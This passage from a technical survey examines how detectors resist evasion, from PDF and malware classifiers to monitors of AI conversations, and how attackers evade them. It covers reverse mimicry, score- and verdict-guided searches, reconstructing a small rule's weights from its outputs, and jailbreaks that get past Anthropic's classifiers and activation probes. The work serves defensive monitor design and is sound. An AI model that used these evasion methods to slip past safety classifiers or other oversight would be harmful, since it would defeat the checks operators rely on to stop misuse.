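Retraining left SL2013 and Hidost vulnerable to reverse mimicry, which places malicious content inside a harmless file. Both detectors record only common structural paths, and the attack put scripts on other paths. Still, Hidost retrained with conserved features did nearly 20% better than Hidost restricted to those features. Tong and colleagues conclude that detectors based on structure may be inherently difficult to harden.

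### Later tests of the idea

In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the conserved-feature classifier from structural paths and compared it with their own detector. Their results for the classifier are less favorable than the original ones.

| Test of the rebuilt classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| False positive rate, original collection | 4.96% |
| False positive rate, newer files | 12.59% |
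| Evasion robustness, reverse mimicry | just over 50% |
| Evasion robustness, simulated attack using gradients | 94% |
| Evasion robustness, simulated genetic search | 71% |

Only reverse mimicry produced real files, and its attacker knew nothing about the detector. The two simulated attacks flipped feature values directly, so some of the "evasions" may correspond to files that no longer work or could not exist. The false positive rates are harder to dismiss. Tong and colleagues mainly reported AUROC, which can be close to 1 even when a detector raises too many false alarms at the threshold its operator uses. A false positive rate of nearly 13% on newer files would make a detector unusable for most purposes, and is about as bad as the clinical monitor's rate.

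Liu and colleagues blame the features, arguing that researchers have kept applying better training methods to the same shallow ones from PDFRate and Hidost. Their own detector translates each object into a simple code, uses a language model to represent its meaning, and passes the whole network of linked objects to another neural network. It caught every reverse mimicry file, with a false positive rate of 0.07% on the original collection and 4.8% on newer files. However, the language model had seen both collections during its unlabeled training. A version trained only on the original collection caught 42% of the reverse mimicry files. The new detector is also less readable, because nobody can inspect its features as they can inspect a path.

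Dyrmishi and colleagues tested Tong's question on other kinds of data. Training on unrealistic attacks protected a detector of botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers) against realistic ones. It gave little or no protection to text classifiers or to a detector of malicious Windows programs, however many unrealistic examples the researchers used. Where training helped, the unrealistic attacks had changed inputs in similar directions and by similar amounts to the realistic ones. The realistic text attack replaced words with synonyms, which makes the text case the closest of the three to conversation monitoring, so the weak protection there is discouraging.

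*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) formalizes a related idea. It calls a detector robust if no change available to the attacker can make a flagged program pass. A detector is monotonic if its score never falls when a feature value rises. A monotonic detector is robust if the attacker's changes can never lower a feature value. GAVEL's published rules are monotonic in their elements, since none contains a NOT. The paper also proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one on some set of features, but it does not show that a person could name those features or that software could measure them reliably.

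### Harm and habit in conversations

Tong and colleagues suggest where conserved features might exist outside PDFs. They propose the presence of a link or attachment for spam, and of particular commands for attacks on databases. In both cases, the attack works through the feature.

Requests for dangerous information are harder to analyze in this way because researchers can't test in a sandbox whether an answer would have helped someone do harm. They rely instead on a judge's opinion or on substitute questions with known answers. They have still run an experiment similar to the deletion test in reverse, in which they remove the harm from a prompt and check whether the detector's evidence of harm also disappears.

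Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested activation probes in *False Sense of Security*. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections as their training data. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions in a different style, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the ones the team tested as harmless. The probes had mostly learned how requests in the malicious collections were phrased.

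These probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two collections that were not in their training data. They learned from only one malicious collection and one harmless one, so they could tell the two apart by surface features such as vocabulary. The probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested had more varied training data and should depend less on one collection's style.

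More variety reduces the problem without removing it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 collections with 105,000 prompts in total. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections, and 0.912 when each test collection was absent from training. To find out why, Fomin examined the weights of readable features from sparse autoencoders, the kind of feature that Qwen-Scope uses. The measure, called retention, is

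r = the minimum over i of w(−i) / w,

where w is a feature's weight after training on everything and w(−i) is its weight when collection i is left out. If a feature's weight is 0.8 and drops to 0.1 without one of the collections, its retention is at most 0.125, and most of its value came from that collection. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind.

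Retention could help a designer discard the worst features, but it is weaker evidence than a sandbox test. A habit shared by attacks in many of the collections could have high retention and still be easy to change. Fomin's test also included no one trying to evade the probe.

### Does a disguise spoil the answer?

In practice, an attacker might still have to keep a feature of the request's form if changing the form made the answer useless. In early 2025 there was good evidence that it often did. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, where they could check the answers, and then used eight existing jailbreaks to get the models to answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

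Jailbreaking has since come to reduce performance less in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured how well the models then answered multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Less capable models often failed because they could not understand the disguised question, a problem more capable models tend to overcome.

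Zhu and colleagues also tested whether evading a classifier more thoroughly does more damage to the model's answers. Their strongest attack was automated and needed only to query Anthropic's deployed classifiers. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced the protected models' performance by less than 5%. In a test on one model, versions of the attack that received lower classifier scores did no more damage to the answers than the others. Most of the other jailbreaks in the comparison rarely got past the classifier.

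Anthropic's classifiers are language models without a list of named features, so this result does not measure how a readable monitor would do. It does weaken any argument that an attacker must give up the useful part of an answer to change how a request looks. However, accuracy fell more on questions that required more reasoning, and the average loss was 40% in a preliminary test on a task that the model had to carry out as an agent.

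### A signal in the answer

If attackers can easily change the form of a request, a monitor might do better to measure whether the model internally represents the content as harmful. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from their decision to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but leave the harmfulness representation in place. A detector built on that representation in the Qwen2 model caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The representation also remained after researchers retrained a model to accept harmful requests.

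In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three types of successful jailbreak whose attackers could only write prompts. Two types suppressed the harmfulness signal while the model was reading the request, but the signal returned when the model began to write the harmful answer. At that point, it was strong for two of the three types and moderate for the third. The team found the same basic structure in five families of models.

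This finding is the closest published analogue, in conversation, of a conserved feature. An attacker writes all of a malicious PDF but only one side of a conversation, and the harmful help has to appear in the model's replies. The finding also supports reading the model's activations as it generates text, as GAVEL does, and Anthropic's switch to an exchange classifier.

There are two reasons to doubt how far the analogy goes. First, Chua and colleagues derived the signal for requests by comparing 300 prompts from one harmful collection with 300 from one harmless collection, and Wang's probes learned phrasing from this kind of comparison. They derived the signal for answers from harmful and harmless replies to prompts, so it may also reflect some differences in subject or style. Second, the attackers in their study were trying to get the model to answer, not to hide the signal while it did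 so. Tong's four conserved features also looked secure until someone attacked the program that measured them.

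## Whether a small model is easier to evade or easier to harden

A monitor with few features seems easier to evade because an attacker has less to change. But it can also be easier to harden, because a short rule is easier to check, and a person or a program can sometimes prove that a whole class of changes will never evade it. Security researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on spam, malicious programs and PDF files.

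### Fewer features, fewer changes

Designers often use fewer features in a detector to save computing time and make its decisions easier to understand, usually keeping the features that give the best accuracy on ordinary data. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies in which this practice made detectors easier to evade. A spam filter that checks for fewer words may be just as accurate on ordinary email, but a spammer may need to change fewer words to get past it.

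Zhang and colleagues looked for a safer way to choose the features. Their method gives each candidate set the value

G + λ × S,

where G is the detector's accuracy on ordinary data and S is the average number of feature changes an attacker needs, rescaled so that the best candidate gets 1. The constant λ sets how much S counts. In an invented example with λ at 0.5, one set of words gives an accuracy of 0.98 and takes 4 changes to evade, and another gives 0.97 and takes 8. Their values are 0.98 + 0.25 = 1.23 and 0.97 + 0.5 = 1.47, so the method picks the second set. Ordinary selection would pick the first.

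For the spam test, the team started from 500 words, each recorded as present or absent, and selected sets of 100, 200, 300 and 400. They set every filter to a false positive rate of 1% and tested it against two attackers, who could each add or remove up to 20 words per email. One attacker had perfect knowledge of the filter, while the other knew the selected words but had to train a surrogate on 500 emails. Without an attack, the two selection methods detected about the same share of spam. Under attack, the attack-aware method did significantly better at every size and against both attackers, but even the attacker with only a surrogate could evade its filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

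The PDF test started with counts of 114 keywords and selected 23, 46, 68 or 91 of them. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing one might break the file, and could add at most 50 per file. Attack-aware selection again did better in most cases, but the results varied a lot between runs. Against the attacker with perfect knowledge, only a few of the differences were statistically significant. The method mainly chose keywords that are more common in malicious files than in harmless ones, and an attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower those counts.

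Both tests compare two ways of choosing the same number of features, so they are better evidence that the choice of features matters than that small sets are weak. The smallest set has 23 features, many more than the clinical monitor's four.

### Concentrated weights

Arithmetic gives a more direct reason to expect trouble. Suppose a harmful input contains all five of a detector's features, and the detector raises an alarm when the weights of the features present add up to 3 or more. The table compares how two sets of weights, each with a total of 6, perform against an attacker who removes the heaviest features first.

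| Features removed | Score with weights 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Score with five weights of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 (no alarm) | 4.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 (no alarm) | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1 (no alarm) | 2.4 (no alarm) |

Removing K features lowers the score by at most K times the largest weight, so a designer who wants to force attackers to remove many features should keep the largest weight small. But if there are d features and their weights add up to W, the largest weight is at least W/d. A detector with four features must put at least a quarter of the total weight on one of them, while a detector with 10,000 features can keep every weight down to a ten-thousandth of the total.

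The invented weights for the clinical monitor (−1, −1, −0.8 and −1) were already nearly equal. The flagged message in that example had a z of 0.8. If its medical relevance score rose by one point, z would fall to −0.2 and the probability to 45%, so the message would pass.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* reports that more even weights made a larger model harder to evade. The researchers worked with Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware that checks an app for features such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses it contains. They kept the 10,000 most informative features and trained a second version with a cap on the size of each weight. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector then changed the features that mattered most. At a false positive rate of 1%, the original version's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, and the capped version's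 after fifteen. The cap only slightly reduced detection of unmodified malware.

For comparison, the team disguised malware with a commercial tool that rewrites much of an app's code but was not designed to evade Drebin. Detection never fell below 90%. Two changes chosen with knowledge of the weights reduced detection more than the tool's extensive rewriting did.

The cap also shifted the attacker's most useful changes from mostly additions, which rarely affect how an app works, to mostly removals, which may break it. But the experiment changed feature values, not working apps, so it didn't measure how often removals would break an app.

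Spreading the weight across features helps only up to a point. In one mimicry attack, malicious apps that were changed enough had nearly the same feature values as harmless ones. The researchers concluded that no learning method could then separate the two, and that the weakness lay in the choice of features.

### Readability against even weights

The Drebin researchers describe a trade-off between security and sparsity. A sparse model gives most features a weight of zero, so a person has fewer weights to read, but an attacker may have fewer features to change. Several of the same researchers tried to find a compromise. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, trained detectors with the penalty

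(1 − ρ) × (sum of the weights' sizes) + ρ × (largest weight's size).

The first part pushes weights to zero, and the second keeps any one weight from dominating. The weights of both detectors in the five-feature example sum to 6, so the first part penalizes them equally. With ρ at 0.5, the total penalty is 5 for the concentrated weights and 3.6 for the even ones, so training would favor the even ones. A higher ρ makes the detector more secure but less sparse.

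In tests on spam and PDF data, detectors trained to limit only the largest weight resisted attack best. Detectors trained to balance security with sparsity were reasonably secure and had many more weights at zero. A designer can therefore get some of both, at least when starting from 100 or 200 features.

Which weights are safest also depends on the attacker. Evenly spread weights are the right defense against someone who changes a few features a lot, such as a spammer who swaps a few words. Sparsity can help against someone who changes every feature very slightly. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) studied that case with images of handwritten digits in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*. Neither case quite fits a monitor with four scores, since rewording one message could change all four a lot.

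The advice to spread the weight has an important exception. Suppose the feature with a weight of 4 is conserved, so that the attacker cannot remove it without losing the harm. The score then never falls below 4, and the alarm always goes off. With even weights, the attacker could keep that feature, remove three others and pass with 2.4. The Drebin researchers treat all features as equally easy to change because it is hard to tell which are not, but they say that a designer who does know should give the robust features more weight. A small model built around one feature that the harm depends on could therefore be harder to evade than a larger one with even weights.

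Evenly spread weights are not a reliable sign of security. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear spam filters and measured how even each filter's weights were and how many changes it took to evade the filter. To their surprise, the correlation was almost zero. They suggest that evenness is a poor measure of security because it ignores which features real emails contain.

### Rules that added content cannot weaken

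One argument for small models is that they can provide guarantees. The simplest comes from monotone rules, such as GAVEL's, in which raising a feature value never lowers the score. If added content can only raise feature values, then adding filler, which worked against pH and PAYL, can't help an attacker. Anyone can check that a linear rule is monotone by confirming that no weight is negative.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotone classifier for Windows programs. They first sorted features by the direction in which an attacker could easily change them. For example, anyone can strip Microsoft's digital signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to obtain one. The team set this feature to 1 when the signature was missing, so that removing it could only make a program look more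 suspicious. Similarly, an attacker can easily add pointless file operations but not remove the ones that the malware needs. The team dropped features that an attacker could easily change in either direction, keeping all or part of 8 of the original 13 categories and about half of the 200,000 features.

Incer and colleagues trained on older programs and tested on newer ones at five different dates. On average, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% at 0.9%. They call the difference in detection, about 13 percentage points, the cost of security.

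If the monotone classifier flags a program, no combination of the changes that the team judged easy will get the program past it, even if the attacker knows every parameter. This guarantee does not cover the 38% of malware that the classifier missed to begin with. It also depends on the team's judgment of what is easy. They admit, for instance, that a malware author could probably do without a particular software library, though it might take some work.

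Running both classifiers and flagging a program if either one flags it recovers part of the lost detection. One such pair detected 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone classifier accounted for 56 of those percentage points, which an attacker cannot reduce with easy changes. The other 17 came only from the ordinary classifier, which an attacker could evade. An attacker has to evade both classifiers to escape detection by the pair, whereas evading either monitor is enough in a cascade.

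Microsoft credits this work in its account of monotone malware models, and explains that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade such a model. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* extends the idea to the log a program produces as it runs. Each new line can raise the estimated chance that the program is malicious but never lower it.

A conversation monitor could treat each new turn in the same way, so that a long harmless discussion after a harmful request would not lower the score. But then a harmless conversation's score can't fall either, which may help explain GAVEL's false alarms on UltraChat.

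### Proving that a class of changes will fail

Monotonicity protects against additions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, wanted guarantees against deletions too. They used the structural features of Hidost, one of the detectors that Tong and colleagues attacked. These features treat a PDF as a tree, with up to 42 main branches in the paper's data. One property they specified for the classifier is that no insertion within a single branch, however large, may turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one. Others require the same for deletions within one or two branches.

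The branch that holds a document's pages has 1,195 features, each of which can be on or off, so nobody could test every variant. The team instead calculated with ranges. In the five-feature example with weights of 1.2, suppose an attacker may remove two particular features. Together these contribute between 0 and 2.4, and the other three contribute 3.6, so the score must lie between 3.6 and 6. Every value in that range raises the alarm, so one calculation proves that none of the attacker's possible changes will work. If the attacker may remove three features, the range is 2.4 to 6 and the proof fails.

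Chen and colleagues define verified robust accuracy as the share of test inputs for which such a proof succeeds. They trained neural networks to do well both on ordinary data and on the worst case in each range, and tested them on about 3,400 malicious PDFs. They also trained monotone classifiers made of small decision trees. The table gives the false positive rate of five models and the share of malicious files that each model provably still flags after any change of the given kind.

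| Model | False positive rate | Deletions in one branch | Insertions in one branch | Deletions in two branches | Insertions anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Network retrained on simulated attacks | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Network trained for proofs, one branch | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Network trained for proofs, one branch and insertions anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |
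| Ten small monotone trees | 1.89% | 5.7% | 98.9% | 0% | 98.9% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the third model, which averages 92.27% over the first three kinds of change and has an ordinary accuracy of 99.74%. It has two layers of 200 units each, so nobody could read its decision rule, which shows that a model can have guarantees without being readable.

But a small model can have provable guarantees too. Each of the ten trees applies at most two tests to a file before giving its answer, so the whole classifier contains no more than 30 tests and a person could read it in a few minutes. It provably flags 98.9% of malicious files whatever anyone adds to them. None of the neural networks has as strong a guarantee against unlimited insertions at the same or a lower false positive rate. But the trees have almost no guarantee against deletions.

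The retrained network shows why a proof is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack. Chen and colleagues, with full knowledge of the model, attacked it using insertions in one branch and failed on 84.6% of the files. Yet the verifier could not prove that any of those files was safe from a better attack of the same kind.

### Attackers outside the guarantee

An attacker can make changes that the proofs do not cover. In a simulation where the attacker had perfect knowledge, six or fewer feature changes were enough to evade the ten trees on any file, and fifteen were enough for monotone classifiers with up to 2,000 trees. When the team turned the altered feature values back into real PDFs, none was still malicious, because the simulated attacker had deleted the harmful part. The simulation alone would have made the trees look nearly useless.

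The team then designed an attack that moved the harmful part elsewhere in the file instead of deleting it. The attacker knew the features and the defense and could see the classifier's scores, but not its internal parameters. The attack evaded a monotone classifier with 100 trees on every file by changing at most about ten features. Because monotonicity blocked evasion by adding filler, the attacker had to alter the harmful part itself, and this attack did so without destroying it.

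The third model in the table took more effort to evade. An attack designed for it had to change at least 263 features to get any file through, whereas changing one feature was enough to get the easiest file past the 100 trees. These counts probably exaggerate the difference in effort, since a single insertion can change hundreds of features. The adaptive attacks needed up to 3.7 times as many file edits against the networks trained for proofs as against the trees.

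The models that took more effort to attack were still not safe. An earlier attack that used the classifier's scores, but was not designed around its defenses, eventually evaded the third model on every file. The fourth model still caught 44% of the files after three weeks of adaptive attack, though Chen and colleagues thought an improved attack could get further. The proofs also did not cover reverse mimicry, which hides malicious content in a harmless file. It always worked against the third model and worked about half the time against the fourth model and the 100 trees.

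### The price in false positives

Hardening a detector can make it flag far too many harmless inputs. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier projects that retrained malware detectors on evasive examples. The false positive rate rose to as much as 85% for PDFs and to 67% for Android apps. This is probably because successful evasions look much like harmless inputs, so a detector that learns to flag every possible evasion will also learn to flag harmless inputs.

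Retraining need not cause that many false positives. Chen and colleagues limited how far the training examples could differ from real malware, and their retrained networks had false positive rates of 0.15% or less. Tong and colleagues similarly restricted their simulated attacks by requiring them to keep the conserved features.

Guarantees produce more false positives than retraining, and broader guarantees produce more than narrow ones. Suppose 100,000 messages contain 100 harmful ones. A false positive rate of 0.07% would produce about 70 false flags, 0.56% about 560 and 1.89% about 1,890. The last figure might be too high for an operator who blocks every flagged conversation, but it would be acceptable in the first stage of a cascade, where a guarantee against evasion would also be especially useful.

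### Guarantees for short lists of rules

The 92.27% figure describes a particular set of test files, and the proofs do not cover other files an attacker may produce. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) aimed for guarantees that hold for every possible input. They used sets of if-then rules, in which each rule adds a number to the score when its conditions hold.

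One of their detectors looks for cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. It has seven features, so it is about as small as the conversation monitors with named features. In a simplified version with two features, one rule subtracts 1.99 from the score if the site runs at most one background task and does not use WebAssembly, a format for fast code in browsers.

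During training, a verifier searches all possible inputs for a pair that breaks a required property. It might find that a site with three background tasks gets a lower score than an otherwise identical site with one. A second program then adjusts the rules so that this pair satisfies the property, and the verifier searches again. When the verifier finds no more violations, the property holds for all inputs. The procedure can fail to find a suitable set of rules, but it succeeded in the experiments.

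The team defined five properties.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | More of a suspicious feature never lowers the score |
| Stability | Changing a given feature moves the score by no more than a fixed amount |
| High confidence | If the detector is, say, 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing only cheap features cannot clear it |
| Redundancy | To clear such an input by changing cheap features, an attacker must change at least one in each of several groups |
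| Small neighborhood | Small changes to any or all of the features move the score only slightly |

A detector of Twitter spam accounts that satisfied all five had a detection rate 5.4% lower and a false positive rate 0.1% higher than an ordinary model that satisfied none. These losses are modest compared with the 13 points that Incer and colleagues lost, though the tasks and guarantees differ.

A person can check some of these properties by hand on a very small rule, but not on a large neural network. In the clinical monitor with invented weights, professionalism runs from 1 to 3 and has a weight of −1, so it can change z by at most 2. A message with a z of 2 or more (a probability of at least 88%) therefore stays flagged even if the student makes it sound perfectly professional, as long as the other three scores do not change.

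### What a guarantee for language would have to specify

The calculation for the clinical monitor applies to scores, not to the words students write. To extend the guarantee to messages, a designer would have to define which rewordings it covers. Chen and colleagues could define changes to a PDF as insertions and deletions in a tree. Counting changed words would not work as well for language, because changing a few words can make a harmful message harmless. Wang and colleagues, for example, turned a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. If a monitor flagged the bomb question and provably kept its verdict through any change of that size, it would also have to flag the bread question.

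The PDF researchers faced a milder version of this problem. Their proofs also covered altered files that no longer did any harm, which they accepted as long as false positives on real harmless files stayed low. Many of the altered files were broken and few people would send one, whereas the harmless requests most similar to a dangerous one are often ordinary questions that many people ask.

The designer would also need to know how far each permitted change can move the features. An insertion into one branch of a PDF can only switch on a known list of Hidost's features. Chen and colleagues rejected PDFRate's features for this purpose because inserting pages can change some of its counts almost without limit. In the clinical monitor, the features come from language models with about 100 million parameters each. A proof would have to include those models or assume a limit on their errors. The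 typical error of 0.44 points for professionalism can't serve as that limit, because it is an average over ordinary messages and an attacker would look for the worst case.

Monotonicity also suits conversations less well than PDFs, because a new sentence can change what earlier ones mean, while a new object in a PDF leaves the others as they were. When the new sentence gives a true and innocent explanation, a monotone monitor could not lower its score, so it would keep some false alarms that a human reviewer would dismiss. Changing a message also changes the model's reply, so a guarantee for a monitor that reads both would have to cover every reply the model might give.

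Finally, the designer would have to decide which features an attacker can easily change. The 2021 team could cite prices for some of its features, since a spammer has to pay to give a fake account many followers. An attacker can fake politeness and apparent relevance with almost no effort. An account's age or payment history would be harder to fake. Software can also read those directly from the provider's records, so a proof about them would not depend on a language model's judgment, but they contain no information about what the user is asking for.

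## What hiding the features, or adding a secret key, buys

Nobody can yet guarantee that a conversation monitor will withstand every rewording, so an operator may prefer to keep the monitor's features private. Attackers can still learn by submitting inputs and watching how the monitor responds, unless the operator withholds that feedback too. Studies of PDF detectors gave attackers different amounts of feature knowledge and feedback.

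### An attacker with two thirds of the feature list

PDFRate ran as a public website that scored any uploaded file from 0% to 100%. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov started from the 135 of its 202 features that were documented and tried to evade the live system with 100 malicious files. They could change 68 features, 33 of which they could only increase. About a third of the features were therefore unknown to them, and another third were known but could not be changed.

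The researchers prepared each attack on their own computers against a surrogate detector and submitted only the finished file. The simpler attack made a malicious file's features resemble those of a harmless one. The stronger attack changed the features step by step to lower the surrogate's score, while keeping them close to those of typical harmless files. Before the attacks, 97 of the 100 files scored 100%.

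| What the attacker knew | Lowest median score after an attack |
|---|---|
| Features | about 33% |
| Features and type of classifier | 37% |
| Features and training data | 29% |
| Features, training data and type of classifier | 28% |

In the second row, knowing the type of classifier seems to hurt the attacker only because the stronger attack does not work on PDFRate's type, a vote among decision trees. An attacker who knew the type could still run the stronger attack on a different kind of surrogate.

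Knowing the features helped the attacker most. With that knowledge alone, the stronger attack altered the files so that at least three quarters scored below 50%, a natural threshold for calling a file malicious. It did so using a surrogate model that was only 61% accurate on PDFRate's own training files. Adding the real training data lowered the median score by only about four more points.

Šrndić and Laskov concluded that a detector built on hand-picked side effects of malice can be protected only by hiding a "critical mass" of knowledge about its features. They preferred to measure something closer to the cause, which is also the idea behind conserved features. In their experiment, hiding a third of the features was not enough. They left the case where all the features are hidden for later, because they knew of no technique for attacking a detector without knowing any of its features.

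An attacker who knows a feature may also be unable to control it. PDFRate's designers worried that an attacker would copy values from harmless files into the few most important features. This attack was very effective in a simulation that changed feature values directly. It mostly failed when Šrndić and Laskov built real files, because they could set only five of the ten most important features and each change disturbed other features. As a defense, the designers proposed retraining on examples of the expected attack. This worked when they predicted the attack correctly, but accuracy fell below 10% against the attack that imitated a whole harmless file.

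### Attackers who have only the detector's answers

Two later studies covered the missing case. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) introduced EvadeML, the score-guided search that Tong and colleagues later used. Its attacker has no feature list, only a rough idea of what the detector measures. EvadeML found a working, undetected variant of all 500 malicious files it started with, for both detectors tested.

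The search against a reimplementation of PDFRate took about a week on one desktop computer. A single change was enough for 162 of the 500 files. In one example, adding some ordinary pages cut the score from 0.998 to 0.43, because it shifted many counts, lengths and positions at once. The attacker did not need to know which of these mattered, because the drop in the score showed that the change had helped.

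The second detector's original result needs correcting because a flaw in feature extraction affected it. Xu and colleagues call this detector Hidost, but it is the one called SL2013 above. In Tong and colleagues' later test, evasion failed for some files but still usually succeeded.

An obvious response is to hide the score and return only a verdict. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) tested an attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject" and does not know the features, the training data or the type of classifier. Because a single verdict gives little information about progress, the attack uses its own score, based on how many random changes a file needs before the verdict flips. It evaded both PDFRate and Hidost with all 500 of the files from the earlier study.

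Dang and colleagues' attack did better than the one that used the detectors' scores, so hiding the scores gave no protection. They suggest this was because their attack also used information from the test of whether a file still worked, and because the scores of a detector that can be fooled don't reliably measure harm.

Limiting the number of queries helped. When Dang and colleagues made Hidost stricter and allowed only 2,500 queries, their attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 8% for random search. A provider that watches accounts might notice an attacker long before the 2,500th query. But an attacker with a private copy of the detector, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, is limited only by computing time.

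Reverse mimicry, an attack that hides malicious content in a harmless file, doesn't require knowing the detector's features or answers. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto described it in 2013, and Šrndić and Laskov report that it worked against PDFRate in a small experiment. The attacker relies only on the general expectation that a detector will accept a file that looks mostly like an ordinary document, and secrecy cannot remove that expectation.

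These studies measured success differently, so their percentages can't be used to rank the attackers. The results do suggest that hiding the features does little against attackers who can keep querying the detector, and that attackers who know the features can largely do without its answers if a surrogate is easy to train. An operator who relies on secrecy therefore has to withhold both the features and the detector's answers.

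That is awkward for a conversation monitor, because if it only logs its flags, the user still receives the harmful answer. Hiding the features also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them, whereas Uetz and colleagues could find mistakes in the Sigma rules because those are public.

### What a score or an explanation gives away

PDFRate's website showed a score for each file and some of the metadata it had extracted, which was meant to help honest users understand the result. Šrndić and Laskov used this output to work out the exact values of some features, then adjusted their own extraction program until it produced the same values, which helped them build the surrogate.

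A small linear rule is especially easy to reconstruct. In the earlier clinical monitor with invented weights, a message with scores of 2, 1, 4 and 2 had a probability of 69%, and raising its medical relevance by one point lowered that to 45%. The formula z = ln(p / (1 − p)) converts these probabilities back to sums of 0.8 and −0.2. The difference, −1, is the weight on medical relevance. The rule has four weights and a constant, so an attacker could recover all of it from five suitably different messages with known feature scores. A student can only guess the feature scores and would need more messages, but probably not many more.

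An explanation can reveal the rule faster. Suppose the monitor's explanation listed the four features' contributions to the flag as −2, −1, −3.2 and −2. The student could divide each contribution by the feature's score to get all four weights at once, then use the probability to get the constant. For a neural network, such an explanation describes the model only near the explained input, so an attacker has to collect many of them, though each still gives more information than a verdict.

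How much an explanation gives away depends on what was secret. GAVEL's rules are public, so telling a user which rule fired reveals little, but showing which tokens triggered an element would reveal the wording that GAVEL's recurrent network reacts to. An operator could show those tokens to reviewers and tell the user only the name of the rule, though the user would then have a weaker basis for an appeal.

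### When people respond to a published rule

Economists and computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. The designer announces a rule, and each person decides whether changing their features is worthwhile. A designer who anticipates this may choose a different rule than a designer who assumes nobody will react.

Suppose a monitor accepts messages that score at least 2 for medical relevance. Rewording a message takes a student one minute per half point, and a student will spend at most one minute to get an answer. Anyone whose message scores at least 1.5 will get through, by rewording it if necessary. A designer who expects this can raise the threshold to 2.5, so that only students whose original messages score at least 2 will get through. This restores the intended cutoff, but a student whose honest message scores 2 now has to spend a minute rewording it.

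The correction works only if everyone has similar motives and needs similar effort to raise a score. Someone willing to spend three minutes can raise a message by 1.5 points, enough to pass the stricter rule from a starting score of 1, while honest students whose messages score 1.9 will give up. A person seeking help with fraud may well value one answer more than an ordinary user does, and a stricter rule would then drive away ordinary users first. Hiding the rule does not entirely avoid this problem, because the attacker is also more willing to spend time probing it.

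Sometimes the easiest way to get a good score is to do what the designer wanted. The example leaves this out because it assumes that rewording changes only how a question looks. A student who learns that the monitor measures medical relevance may ask more relevant questions. Similarly, large email providers publish requirements for bulk senders, such as authenticating their mail and offering an easy way to unsubscribe. Senders who comply become easier to trace and unsubscribe from, whatever their motives.

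A borrower who learns that late payments lower a credit score can start paying on time, which makes the loan safer. The borrower might also get added to a relative's old account, which improves the credit record without making the loan safer. Whether disclosure improves behavior or only the record depends on which response is easier.

Publishing a misuse monitor's features is useful when it leads attackers to give up the harm. Publishing GAVEL's tax scam rule, for example, would help if scammers responded by dropping the threat, but not if they only rephrased it. An operator could therefore publish the features that are hard to fake and keep secret those that attackers could satisfy by changing their tone. Professionalism is one of the latter, so it would be a poor feature to publish, although most people would guess it anyway.

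### A secret mask for network traffic

A defender can publish a detector's design and keep only a random key secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. PAYL's designers made an early attempt at this after PAYL failed against blended packets. *Anagram*, by Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, describes the new detector as resistant to mimicry. The detector stores the short runs of bytes that occur in normal traffic, much as Forrest's detector stores runs of system calls, and scores a packet by the share of its runs that are unfamiliar.

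This change alone defeated the existing attack. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo then adapted the attack by padding its packets with normal text from the target website. The attack still needed room for its own code, so at least 15% to 20% of the runs remained unfamiliar. The detector caught every version, though in the worst case this required a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

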